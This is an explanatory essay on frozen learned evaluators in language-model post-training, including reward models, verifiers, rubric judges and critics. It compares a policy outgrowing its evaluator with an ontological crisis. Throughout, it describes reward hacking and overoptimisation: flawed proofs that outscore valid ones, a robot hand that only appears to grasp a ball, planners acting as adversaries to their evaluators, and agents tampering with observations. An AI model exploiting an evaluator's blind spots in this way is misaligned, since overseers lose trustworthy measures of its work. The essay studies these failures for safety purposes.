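# Fixed learned evaluators and policies that outgrow them

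## Learned evaluators and the idea of an ontological crisis

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to continue text, but developers rarely release it in that state. They first put it through post-training, in which the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions.

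For some tasks, the scorer can be an ordinary program, such as a test suite that runs the policy's code. Nobody can write a program that scores how clear an explanation is or how tactful a letter is, so developers train another model to do it. Any learned function that does this scoring is an *evaluator*. Developers often keep its parameters fixed throughout the policy's training, which makes it a *frozen evaluator*.

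Training updates the policy at every step but leaves the evaluator fixed, so a policy that improves enough may learn to make distinctions that the evaluator cannot. Years before anyone trained a chatbot this way, writers on AI had described a similar problem for a single agent whose goal refers to a model of the world that the agent has since abandoned. They called it an ontological crisis. Whether the resemblance is more than a metaphor depends on how each problem works, and the evaluator's is easier to explain first.

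### From comparisons to a score

Most evaluators are trained on comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and Atari video games, and found that in some domains people could compare two pieces of behaviour more easily than they could score one. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to score with a hand-written formula.

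With a language model, the two clips become two responses to the same prompt. A *reward model* is a network that developers train on such preferences, or on other labels, to give any response a score. The link between scores and preferences is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the notation of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two responses, and *r* is the score:

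$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first response. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. As with Elo, only the gaps matter. Adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 4 alone does not show whether a response is good.

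To fit the reward model, developers collect many triples of a prompt, a chosen response *y*_c and a rejected response *y*_r, and adjust the network to reduce the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A pair adds about 0.31 to this loss when the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the network most strongly on pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

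Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small linear layer, a "head", at the end. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long vector of numbers, its hidden state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the head turns that vector into a single score. The score can therefore depend only on information in the vector, so two responses with the same vector receive the same score, however different they are to an expert reader. The head discards more information because it measures the vector along only one direction. Here, a model's *ontology* means the set of distinctions that its internal representation can encode. A reward model's ontology comes from its pretraining and the comparisons in its data, and it stops changing when training ends.

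### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers can let the policy write responses and reinforce the ones that score well. They seldom maximise the score alone. The standard objective, which *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives in its current form, is

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

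(RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy π produces. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, normally a copy of the policy from just before this stage of training. *KL divergence* measures the drift. It is the log-probability the policy assigns to a response minus the log-probability the reference assigns to it, averaged over the responses the policy now produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often produces text that the reference would almost never produce. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

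Developers use the penalty because they do not fully trust the score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, describes the penalty as a way to mitigate *overoptimisation*, in which the evaluator's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the common scheme, in which the policy receives the reward model's score once, at the last token of the response, and a KL penalty at every token. The penalty's weight, β, is chosen by trial. In that paper's experiments, β was 0.05 for smaller reward models, while runs with larger ones, of 70 billion parameters, did better at 0.0325.

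The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the reference model reweighted by the score, though real training only approaches this ideal. If β is 0.05 and one of two responses to a prompt scores 0.1 higher, its odds against the other are e², or about 7.4, times what they were under the reference model. If the two scores are equal, the odds don't change. Suppose one response is a sound proof, the other only looks like one, and the reward model gives both the same high score. Training then makes both more common by the same factor. The policy may by now be able to tell them apart, but the reward is the same whichever it produces.

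### What each evaluator reads and when it changes

Reward models are one of several kinds of evaluator, and the differences between these kinds matter for the comparison with an ontological crisis. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, keeps four language models in memory at once. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two that change during training, the policy and the value model, and two that are frozen, the reward model and the reference model.

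The reward model takes in a prompt and a complete response and returns one number. Besta and colleagues explain that freezing the reward model keeps the objective stationary while the policy trains. Freezing also saves memory, since a model that isn't being trained doesn't need to store gradients. But the reward model doesn't have to be frozen. In the robot and Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people kept comparing new clips while the policy trained, and the reward predictor kept learning from their answers. The objective therefore changed during training, which influenced the choice of learning algorithm, but they report that the policy performed better and could not exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

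For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, developers often want to evaluate correctness and have labels for it. A *verifier* is a model trained to decide whether a solution or proof is correct. One common form, the *outcome reward model*, estimates at every token the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. Its labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument counts as correct. A *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps, either instead of the result or in addition to it. Lambert describes the usual training data as labeling each step correct, neutral or incorrect. Both kinds of model read text and normally stay fixed after training.

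A *value head*, or critic, has a different job. It takes in the prompt and the part of the response written so far, and predicts how much reward the current policy will go on to collect:

$$V^{\pi}(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\text{reward still to come} \mid x,\, y_{<t}\big]$$

The prediction serves as a baseline. If a response turns out better than the critic predicted at some token, the algorithm makes that token more likely; if it turns out worse, the algorithm makes it less likely. The correct prediction is the average reward over what the current policy would write next, so it changes when the policy changes. For example, the value of a half-finished proof rises as the policy learns to complete it. PPO therefore refits the critic after every batch of responses, by regression on the rewards that batch received.

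The reward model and the critic can start as the same network. The InstructGPT developers initialised the critic from the reward model's weights, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* does the same. The reward model then stays fixed, while the critic is updated as the policy changes. Because the reward model defines what counts as success, a poor one trains the policy toward a different goal. A poor critic, in the textbook case, only makes training less efficient, because the critic's role is to reduce noise in the learning signal without biasing it.

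Many recent systems have no critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common choice for reasoning models, has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. This removes one trainable evaluator. The reward may still come from a learned model, but that model is usually frozen.

Increasingly it comes from a *judge*, a language model or classifier that grades outputs. Usually this is an off-the-shelf language model with a prompt that explains how to grade, often including a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an example from medicine and science. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge then graded outputs against those criteria to produce the reward. Such a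 judge is frozen in the plainest sense, because the developers running the training never change its weights and sometimes cannot. *Rubricon* (2026), for instance, trains Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on medical conversations graded by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Better rubrics raised scores on the final test, which the same Gemini model graded using rubrics written by experts. However, the test would also have missed any distinction that the judge could not make in training.

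The goal of rubric-based training depends on the judge as well as the rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on rubric rewards from five different judges, and the choice of judge alone made the resulting scores vary substantially. Each judge is a network that interprets the rubric's words through its own ontology, and the policy learns from that interpretation.

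| Evaluator | Input | Output | Does it change while the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and complete response | One score | Usually not |
| Verifier (outcome reward model) | Problem and solution | Probability that the answer is correct | Usually not |
| Process reward model | Problem and reasoning up to the end of a step | A score for each step | Usually not |
| Value head (critic) | Prompt and partial response | Reward the current policy will still collect | Yes, after every batch |
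| Judge | Grading instructions, often a rubric, plus prompt and response | A grade or a preference | Usually not |

Most of the evaluators in the table are separate networks that receive text and build their own representation of it. But a value head can also be the last layer of a network it shares with the policy. Its immediate input is then the policy's hidden state, and training the policy can change what that input means.

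### When an agent replaces its model of the world

The term ontological crisis applies to people as well as machines. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much early writing on AI alignment appeared, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. The believer's motives made sense within a certain view of life. Without that view, some of those motives are directed at things the person no longer believes in, and the person has to work out again what to care about.

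The formal treatment comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). It considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions with a model of its environment, which de Blanc calls its ontology. The agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the function may no longer apply to anything. For example, suppose an agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a model based on quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent now predicts the world better but cannot compute how well it is doing. It cannot plan again until something translates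 the old goal into the new model's terms.

Call the old ontology *O*₀ and the new one *O*₁. The utility function *U* assigns numbers to states of *O*₀ only. The proposed remedy is to leave *U* as it is and construct a map φ that takes each state of *O*₁ back to *O*₀. The translated goal is then *U*∘φ: first find the old equivalent of the new state, then look up its utility. An exact equivalent may not exist, so φ is stochastic. It takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

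$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_{s' \in O_0} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U(s')$$

The remaining problem is how to choose φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels a programmer gave the states, and to come as close as possible to a one-to-one match. To make these requirements precise, De Blanc uses only small models of a particular type. At each time step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a hidden state with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. Both ontologies have the same possible actions and observations.

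The criterion needs a second map in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, either model can approximate the other's predictions. Translating a state from the new model to the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should give the same result as predicting directly in the new model. This should hold for every action, and with the models' roles reversed. The two models should also agree, after translation, about what the agent will observe. KL divergence, which is used to measure drift in RLHF, here measures each disagreement between the two models, and the chosen maps minimize the total.

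De Blanc tests the idea on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, settled on several different solutions, of which the best was this:

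| Square of the new corridor | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row shows how φ spreads one square of the new corridor over the four squares of the old one. The end squares and the squares next to them map to their old counterparts. The middle square has no counterpart, so φ splits it about evenly between the old second and third squares. The translated utility, in the last column, is 1 for the fifth square and 0 for the rest. The agent should still walk to the right end, as common sense suggests.

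The goal carries over so well because the agent can see the right end in both models, so a map that matches observations can hardly pair that square with anything else. A goal about the interior would have carried over a little less well. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give utility 1 to the new second square and 0.503 to the middle one, though the agent never had any preference about a middle square. The 0.503 comes from the geometry of the match between the two models. It is a sensible extrapolation, but it would be hard to say that the agent or its programmers had wanted it all along.

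De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it applies only to this class of models and is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. A modern network is far larger than the corridor example, and it does not come with a list of its states.

### The question for frozen evaluators

De Blanc also considers avoiding the crisis by defining utility over percepts, the agent's raw inputs. The set of possible inputs stays the same however often the agent changes its theory of what lies behind them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a universal agent, works this way, since it maximises the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because builders care about what an agent does to the world, and a signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may seek to manipulate.

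An evaluator that reads text looks much like this escape route. It takes strings of tokens as input, and however far the policy advances, it still writes strings of tokens, which the reward model or judge will score. Nothing becomes undefined the way temperature did for the agent without atoms. A value head on a shared network is more exposed, because it depends on the policy's own states, which can change.

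But an evaluator can score every input even if its goal no longer makes sense. It scores text using its own representation, which has only the distinctions it had when its training ended. At every training step, the policy expresses its richer picture of a problem as text, and the evaluator interprets that text through its older picture to produce a score. This process translates between the two pictures without anyone having chosen the translation, computed it or checked how well it fits, whereas in de Blanc's scheme someone computes the translation φ and checks its fit.

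The closing pages of de Blanc describe a variant even closer to current practice, in which programmers would give the agent a single model, specify utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. Reward models are made in roughly this way, from a limited set of labelled cases, and *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues that any agent with complex goals in a complex environment will need a learned utility function of this kind. The danger that LessWrong associates with an ontological crisis is that the agent keeps using its old preferences and goals after its model of the world has changed. With a frozen evaluator, this continued use is deliberate. It remains to be settled whether the evaluator relates to the policy as *U* relates to an agent that has moved from *O*₀ to *O*₁, or is simply a fallible grader of texts whose mistakes have a more ordinary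 explanation.

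## Theory: is a frozen evaluator a utility function with a fixed ontology?

De Blanc's agent consults its goal whenever it chooses an action. In language model training, the policy and the evaluator are usually separate networks. The analogy with an ontological crisis holds only if the evaluator corresponds to the goal and the policy's growing knowledge corresponds to the new world model.

### Why a fixed goal breaks

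The essay *AGI will have learnt reward models* starts with an agent whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. Someone has to write the function that counts them, and its input can be either the agent's observations or the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world.

If the utility function takes observations as input, the designers must know in advance what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the agent's sensors. The function also counts only the paperclips in view, so the agent loses utility whenever it looks away from them, even to make more. And if the agent gains a new camera or loses an old one, the format of the function's input changes.

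An internal estimate avoids some of this, because it can include paperclips that the agent isn't looking at. But an agent that keeps learning keeps revising its internal state, and a fixed function can't adapt to those revisions. The essay describes the function as "mangled" as a result.

Suppose the agent's internal state is a pair of numbers, paperclips first and staples second, and the utility function returns the first. Ten paperclips and three staples give the state (10, 3) and a utility of 10. After more learning, the network stores the same facts in the opposite order, as (3, 10). The function now returns 3, and the agent can raise its utility only by making staples. Anyone who knew about the swap could repair the function by making it return the second number. The repair is harder if the new state has no number for paperclips, only the positions and shapes of pieces of wire, because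 somebody then has to decide how bent a wire must be to count as a paperclip.

This is why, according to the essay, agents with complex goals will probably need a learned utility function. Chess and Go are exceptions, because their rules fix both the possible states and what it means to win. In other domains, the learned function will have to grow along with the agent's world model. The essay makes a fairly optimistic argument that if the same kind of network learns both the values and the facts, the values should generalise about as far as the facts do.

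That optimism depends on the two improving together. A frozen evaluator can't improve, so a frozen reward model resembles the fixed function that the essay rejects, even though it was learned.

### Goals that move with the model

An agent could also keep a fixed description of its goal and work out afresh, each time its model changes, what the description refers to. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed this as a remedy for a different problem: agents that draw utility from their observations may tamper with the observations. Hibbard's agent computes its utility in two steps. From its history *h* of actions and observations, it first infers the most probable program *q* that could have produced that history:

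$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here ρ(*q*) is a prior that favours short programs. The agent then computes utility from the hidden states *z* of the program it has inferred, weighted by their probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

The designers cannot know which program the agent will learn, so they write the goal as a specification, such as a description of a particular person and of good health. A matching procedure then binds this description to some structure in the learned model. If the agent relearns its model, the binding may change too.

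In Hibbard's toy example, the world has three true-or-false variables and the agent sees two. Its goal is to make one of its actions match "the environment variable that is not observed". At first the agent's model has no such variable. But the two visible variables usually run through a cycle of seven patterns, which no model with only two such variables can produce, so the agent infers a third, and the goal then refers to that variable. The agent could also overwrite its own observations, but it doesn't, because it would then estimate the hidden variable less accurately and score lower.

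Hibbard points out that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. The agent then fails or keeps learning to look for a match. A rubric is such a specification, and the judge matches its terms to features of a text. When the judge is frozen, its training has already fixed what counts as "clear" or "well supported", and nothing the policy learns can change that.

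A published plan for brain-like AI would attach value directly to a concept in the agent's own world model. The designers would find the activity pattern that represents "human flourishing", perhaps by noting which units activate when people in videos say the phrase. They would then edit the agent's value function to give that pattern a very high value and everything else a value of zero. The agent would favour a plan to the extent that thinking about it activated the concept.

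This plan needs no matching procedure, because the concept is already part of the model and changes with it. But a concept is a loose set of associations, and further learning can separate them. For example, people greatly altered by technology might flourish in ways that fit only some of those associations. The plan's author admits to not knowing what the agent would do then, and has no way to control it beyond hoping for the best.

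### When one concept becomes several

Researchers in AI safety call this *model splintering*. Formally, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments in which the model works, and a probability distribution that links the features. A refinement is a better model that covers at least the same situations, with a map *q* that converts each new description into an old one by dropping the added detail. For example, the ideal gas law treats a litre of any gas at a given temperature and pressure as the same case, while the more accurate van der Waals equations distinguish nitrogen from oxygen.

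An old reward function *R* carries over to any new function *R*\* that agrees with it on the cases both cover, meaning that *R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)) in those cases. Many new functions usually meet this condition. If the natural candidates among them disagree about cases that can now arise, the reward has splintered.

Take a sorting machine that earns one point for each red object. In its factory, every red object is also smooth and cubic, and all the others are blue, furry eggs. Counting smooth objects, or cubes, gives the same total as counting red ones, and so does any weighted mixture:

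$$\alpha R_{\text{red}} + \beta R_{\text{smooth}} + \gamma R_{\text{cube}}, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

Then a red, furry cube arrives. It is worth one point if the machine counts red objects and zero if it counts smooth ones, and there is no way to tell from the factory's records which is right.

A reward model is in a similar position. Its training picks one of many functions that fit the comparisons in its data, and the policy may later write responses to which those functions give different scores. But this can happen without any change of ontology. A critic of the splintering framework gives the example of a classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs and has learned to tell them apart by colour. It labels a white cat as a dog because it still uses the same features on a new kind of input.

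The critic distinguishes between inputs moving outside a system's training distribution and a learning system refining its own model. As a precaution, engineers would watch the inputs in the first case and change how the system learns in the second. A frozen evaluator never refines its own model, so if its use leads to anything like a crisis, the crisis is a mismatch between the evaluator and a policy that has kept learning.

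### Is the score the policy's goal?

So far the argument has treated the evaluator as the policy's utility function, but most training doesn't use it that way. The basic update follows the gradient

$$\nabla \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where *b* is a baseline. The score sets the size and direction of an update that makes a response more or less likely. After that, the algorithm has no more use for it. Developers can delete the reward model when training ends, and the policy will behave exactly as before, whereas de Blanc's agent could not act without its utility function. Training might leave the policy with goals that differ from the score, or with habits that no goal describes well. If the policy's world model then changes, the evaluator's parameters don't reveal what becomes of those goals.

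One reply appeals to the exact solution of the training objective, but that solution describes the ideal policy's behaviour and leaves open what the policy represents or aims at. The ideal policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(*r*/β), and a policy that reached it would act as if it were maximising the score minus a penalty for drift. This is a weak claim. *General agents contain world models* (2025) discusses a classical theorem by Savage, which shows that any agent that meets certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it had a utility function and a set of beliefs. The paper notes that one may be able to fit such a pair even to a policy that acts purely at random, which needs no knowledge of the world.

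The objection therefore defeats one version of the analogy, in which the policy's own goal no longer refers to anything. Much of the worry about frozen evaluators remains, because an evaluator that gives a sound proof and a convincing fake the same score trains the policy poorly, whatever the policy's goal is.

The analogy is much closer when the evaluator chooses actions directly. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes *n* responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In tree search, the evaluator decides which partial solutions to extend. The policy and the evaluator then form one agent, in which the policy supplies the options and the evaluator ranks them. If engineers replace the policy with a more knowledgeable one but keep the old evaluator, the options come from the new ontology and the preferences from the old one. *AGI will have learnt reward models* adds that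 a planner in such a system acts as an adversary to its own evaluator. It searches for high scores, and an input that the evaluator scores too highly is often easier to find than a real solution.

The analogy also requires the policy to have a world model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, supports this with a theorem about an agent that learns how the mechanisms in its environment have changed and responds with a policy. The agent's *regret* is the gap in utility between that policy and the best one for the changed environment. Under some regularity assumptions, and for almost all environments of the type studied, if an agent has low regret across all local changes, then its policies determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. The model is exact if the regret is zero. No language model has faced every such change, so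 the theorem is at most suggestive for real policies.

The theorem also complicates the idea that a policy outgrows its evaluator. If the utility is the frozen evaluator's score, the theorem guarantees only that the policy models what affects that score. It gives no reason to expect the policy to learn a distinction that the evaluator cannot draw, because that distinction has no effect on the score. The policy would have to learn it some other way, for example in pretraining or from tasks that a program checks. Outgrowing is therefore most plausible when the policy is larger than the evaluator or also learns from other rewards.

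Evaluators can have world models. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined an agent trained with PPO to play Crafter, a survival game. The experiments changed only one detail of a game state at a time and recorded how the value function's prediction changed. After many training steps, the value function reflected the requirements for particular achievements, the causes of gains and losses in health, and the finite amount of reward in the game. It also used the tools and materials in the agent's inventory as a measure of progress through the game, a shortcut that is reliable only while a full inventory accompanies real progress.

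### Three ways a score can fail

A more direct objection is that reward models and judges read text, so they return a number however much the policy has learned. They therefore can't fail the way a specification in Hibbard's scheme does when it matches nothing.

This rules out the literal form of the analogy for most evaluators, but their scores can still be wrong. Let *h*(*y*) be a reward model's internal representation of a text *y*, and let *w* be the weights of its linear head, so that the score is *r* = *w*·*h*(*y*). An error in the score can come from the input, the representation or the head.

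A score is *undefined* when the evaluator's input no longer exists or no longer means what it meant in training. For example, the paperclip function still returns a number when it reads a reordered state, but the number is meaningless. This can happen to a value head on a network that continues to train, but not to a reward model that reads text.

A *missing distinction* occurs when the policy tells apart two cases that the evaluator's representation merges, so that *h*(*y*₁) = *h*(*y*₂). Training the head on new data cannot separate them.

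A *misjudged input* is one that the evaluator can represent but scores wrongly because the training data contained nothing like it. The relevant information is present in *h*(*y*), but the weights *w* map it to the wrong score.

An error alone isn't enough to tell which of these has occurred. The classifier that calls a white cat a dog may have discarded everything except colour, in which case it represents a white cat and a white dog identically. Or it may also encode the shape of the ears but not use it, because training never required it to. To find out, an engineer could freeze the representation, label some white cats and black dogs, and refit only the last layer. If the classifier then classifies new white cats correctly, the representation already encoded the distinction.

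| Failure | Where the fault lies | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined score | The input has changed its meaning | The evaluator works on the old network's states but not on the new network's states for the same texts; a fitted map from new states to old ones repairs the scores |
| Missing distinction | The representation merges cases that the policy separates | A classifier trained on the policy's internal states separates the cases; one trained on the evaluator's states cannot, even with many labels |
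| Misjudged input | The head scores a represented case wrongly | A classifier trained on the evaluator's frozen states separates the cases, and refitting the head with new labels corrects the scores |

A simple classifier may miss a distinction that the evaluator encodes in a complicated way or in an earlier layer, so one failed test is weak evidence that the distinction is missing. An evaluator may also encode a distinction so faintly that a little noise hides it, which puts the case somewhere between the last two rows. Retraining the whole evaluator doesn't separate those two rows either, because it can create a new distinction as easily as it can reweight an old one. The check on the policy is also essential, because the policy hasn't outgrown the evaluator if neither network can recognise a flawed proof.

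Only an undefined score is an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense. A missing distinction partly resembles one, because the evaluator reduces a richer description of the world to a poorer one and may lose something of value. A misjudged input requires no difference in ontology, since even a policy that knows less than its evaluator could happen to produce a strange string that scores well. Because misjudged inputs can also lead to overoptimisation, overoptimisation alone is poor evidence of a crisis.

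### True and judged returns

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, provide mathematics that can describe a distinction that an evaluator fails to make. Their evaluators are people, whose feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable. One of their motivating cases is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, a hand in front of the ball could look like a hand holding it, so people rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré reason that if designers knew what the evaluator believed had happened, they could treat the feedback as a judgment of that event instead of the real one.

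They call the full record of what the AI did a trajectory, ξ. A proof that the AI has written can serve as an example. The evaluator cares about a list of features, and the vector λ(ξ) gives the true strength of each feature in the trajectory. A second vector, *R*, gives the weight that the evaluator places on each feature. The *true return* is the weighted sum:

$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle$$

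The evaluator has only an observation *o* to go on, and forms beliefs ε(*o*) about how strongly each feature is present. This gives the *judged return*:

$$G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \langle \varepsilon(o), R \rangle$$

The two can differ even when the evaluator has access to everything, because it can be given a whole proof and still be unable to check it.

Applying this to a learned evaluator is a further step. We can at least try to separate a person's values from their beliefs, but the same training gives a reward model both, and the model has no list of features. The formulas still show clearly what can go wrong.

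Suppose proofs have two features, clarity and validity, with weights *R* = (1, 4). One proof is valid and the other is slightly clearer but flawed. The evaluator treats both as valid:

| | True features | True return | Features as judged | Judged return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | (1, 1) | 5 | (1, 1) | 5 |
| Flawed proof | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | (1.2, 1) | 5.2 |

The evaluator correctly gives validity four times the weight of clarity but still ranks the flawed proof first. The flawed proof scores 0.2 higher, so with β = 0.05, the ideal solution of the training objective multiplies its odds relative to the valid one by e⁴, or about 55.

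Suppose the designers don't know *R* and try to work it out from the two judged returns. If they assume that the evaluator saw the true features, they solve *R*₁ + *R*₂ = 5 and 1.2*R*₁ = 5.2, and get weights of about 4.33 for clarity and 0.67 for validity. If they know that the evaluator took both proofs to be valid, the second equation becomes 1.2*R*₁ + *R*₂ = 5.2, and they get the correct weights, 1 for clarity and 4 for validity. They can then give the flawed proof its true return of 1.2 instead of the evaluator's 5.2.

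Lang and Forré work out when such a rescue is possible. Let Λ be the map from weights to true returns, 𝓔 the map from weights to judged returns, and 𝒱 the set of weights that the designers consider possible. The *ambiguity* that remains after all the feedback is in is

$$\mathrm{Amb} = \Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V})$$

If every allowed change to the weights that preserves all the judged returns also preserves the true returns, the ambiguity vanishes and the feedback determines the true return of every trajectory. This holds whenever each trajectory's true features are a linear combination of the features that the evaluator perceived across all the observations. In the example, (1, 1) and (1.2, 1) point in different directions, so every pair of features is a linear combination of them.

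The rescue fails if the evaluator never perceives a feature. In another of their examples, a person reviews four blocks of code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability that the reviewer misses, so the reviewer perceives its features as (0, 0, 0, 1) instead of (1, 0, 0, 1). Because the reviewer sees no vulnerabilities in the other blocks either, the feedback fits any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one, and a designer could infer a goal that rewards insecure code. Adding a fifth block in which the reviewer does notice a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even if the reviewer still misses the earlier one. An evaluator that sometimes overlooks a feature can therefore provide enough information to correct its own errors if the designers know what it perceived, but an evaluator with no representation of the feature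 cannot.

Reward models face an extra difficulty because they usually learn from comparisons, which depend only on the gap between two scores. In the proof example, the gap is 0.2*R*₁ + 0*R*₂. Validity cancels out because the evaluator represents both proofs as valid. If the gap is 0.2, then *R*₁ is 1, but *R*₂ could be anything. If the evaluator represents every proof as valid, no number of comparisons can determine how much validity is worth, or whether the flawed proof is really the better one.

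Ordinary training doesn't make this correction. It rewards the policy with the judged return, here 5.2 for a proof worth 1.2. To correct the reward, engineers would have to know ε. That may be easier when the evaluator is a frozen network than when it is a person, because they can run the network on any text and record its internal states. But those states are long vectors of unlabelled numbers, and the engineers would still have to find out which features they encode.

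### Translating between ontologies

Designers don't have an exact list of a person's features either, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. Designers may instead use a larger model that *covers* the evaluator's, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true and judged returns that the evaluator's own model can produce. One way to guarantee this is a linear translation Ψ from the larger set of features, marked with hats, to the evaluator's:

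$$\Psi(\hat{\lambda}(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi), \qquad \Psi(\hat{\varepsilon}(o)) = \varepsilon(o)$$

The first condition translates the true features, and the second translates the beliefs. Like de Blanc's map, Ψ takes the new description to the old one. Its transpose takes the old weights *R* to the new weights Ψᵀ*R*.

Suppose the larger model has features for clarity, correct calculations and coverage of all the cases, and that the evaluator's "validity" is the average of the last two. The weights (1, 4) then become (1, 2, 2). A clear proof whose calculations are correct but which leaves out a case has features (1, 1, 0), so it scores 3 under the translated weights. A mathematician would call the proof invalid and give it only the 1 point for clarity, because validity requires both correct calculations and complete coverage. No linear translation of these three features can express "both".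 The larger model would need a separate feature for it, so requiring the translation to be linear is a real restriction.

If the covering model has no ambiguity, designers can recover the true return without knowing the evaluator's own model. But a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care about the scene's orientation, so rotations and reflections count as the same state. A larger model distinguishes all sixteen arrangements of hand and button. If the designers assume that the reward ignores orientation too, the ambiguity vanishes. If they allow different rewards for different orientations, some ambiguity remains, because the evaluator has only a partial view of the grid. Designers who use a richer ontology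 therefore need more information, including which of its distinctions don't matter.

The grid also shows that an evaluator's coarseness does harm only if the true return differs between the cases it merges. An evaluator that merges two rotations of a scene, or two equally good phrasings of an answer, loses nothing of value. Counting every distinction that the policy draws and the evaluator doesn't would therefore overstate the problem.

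For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from the internal features of a large pretrained model. They are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal states linearly to features that people can interpret. They call the proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical.

### Incoherent behaviour or a different goal

Writers disagree about what an agent would do once its utility function had broken. *AGI will have learnt reward models* predicts that the agent's actions wouldn't consistently pursue any goal, because a planner that optimises hard enough will choose plans that fit the noise in its reward model. This would be reassuring in one respect, because the accuracy of the reward model would limit how well the agent could optimise anything.

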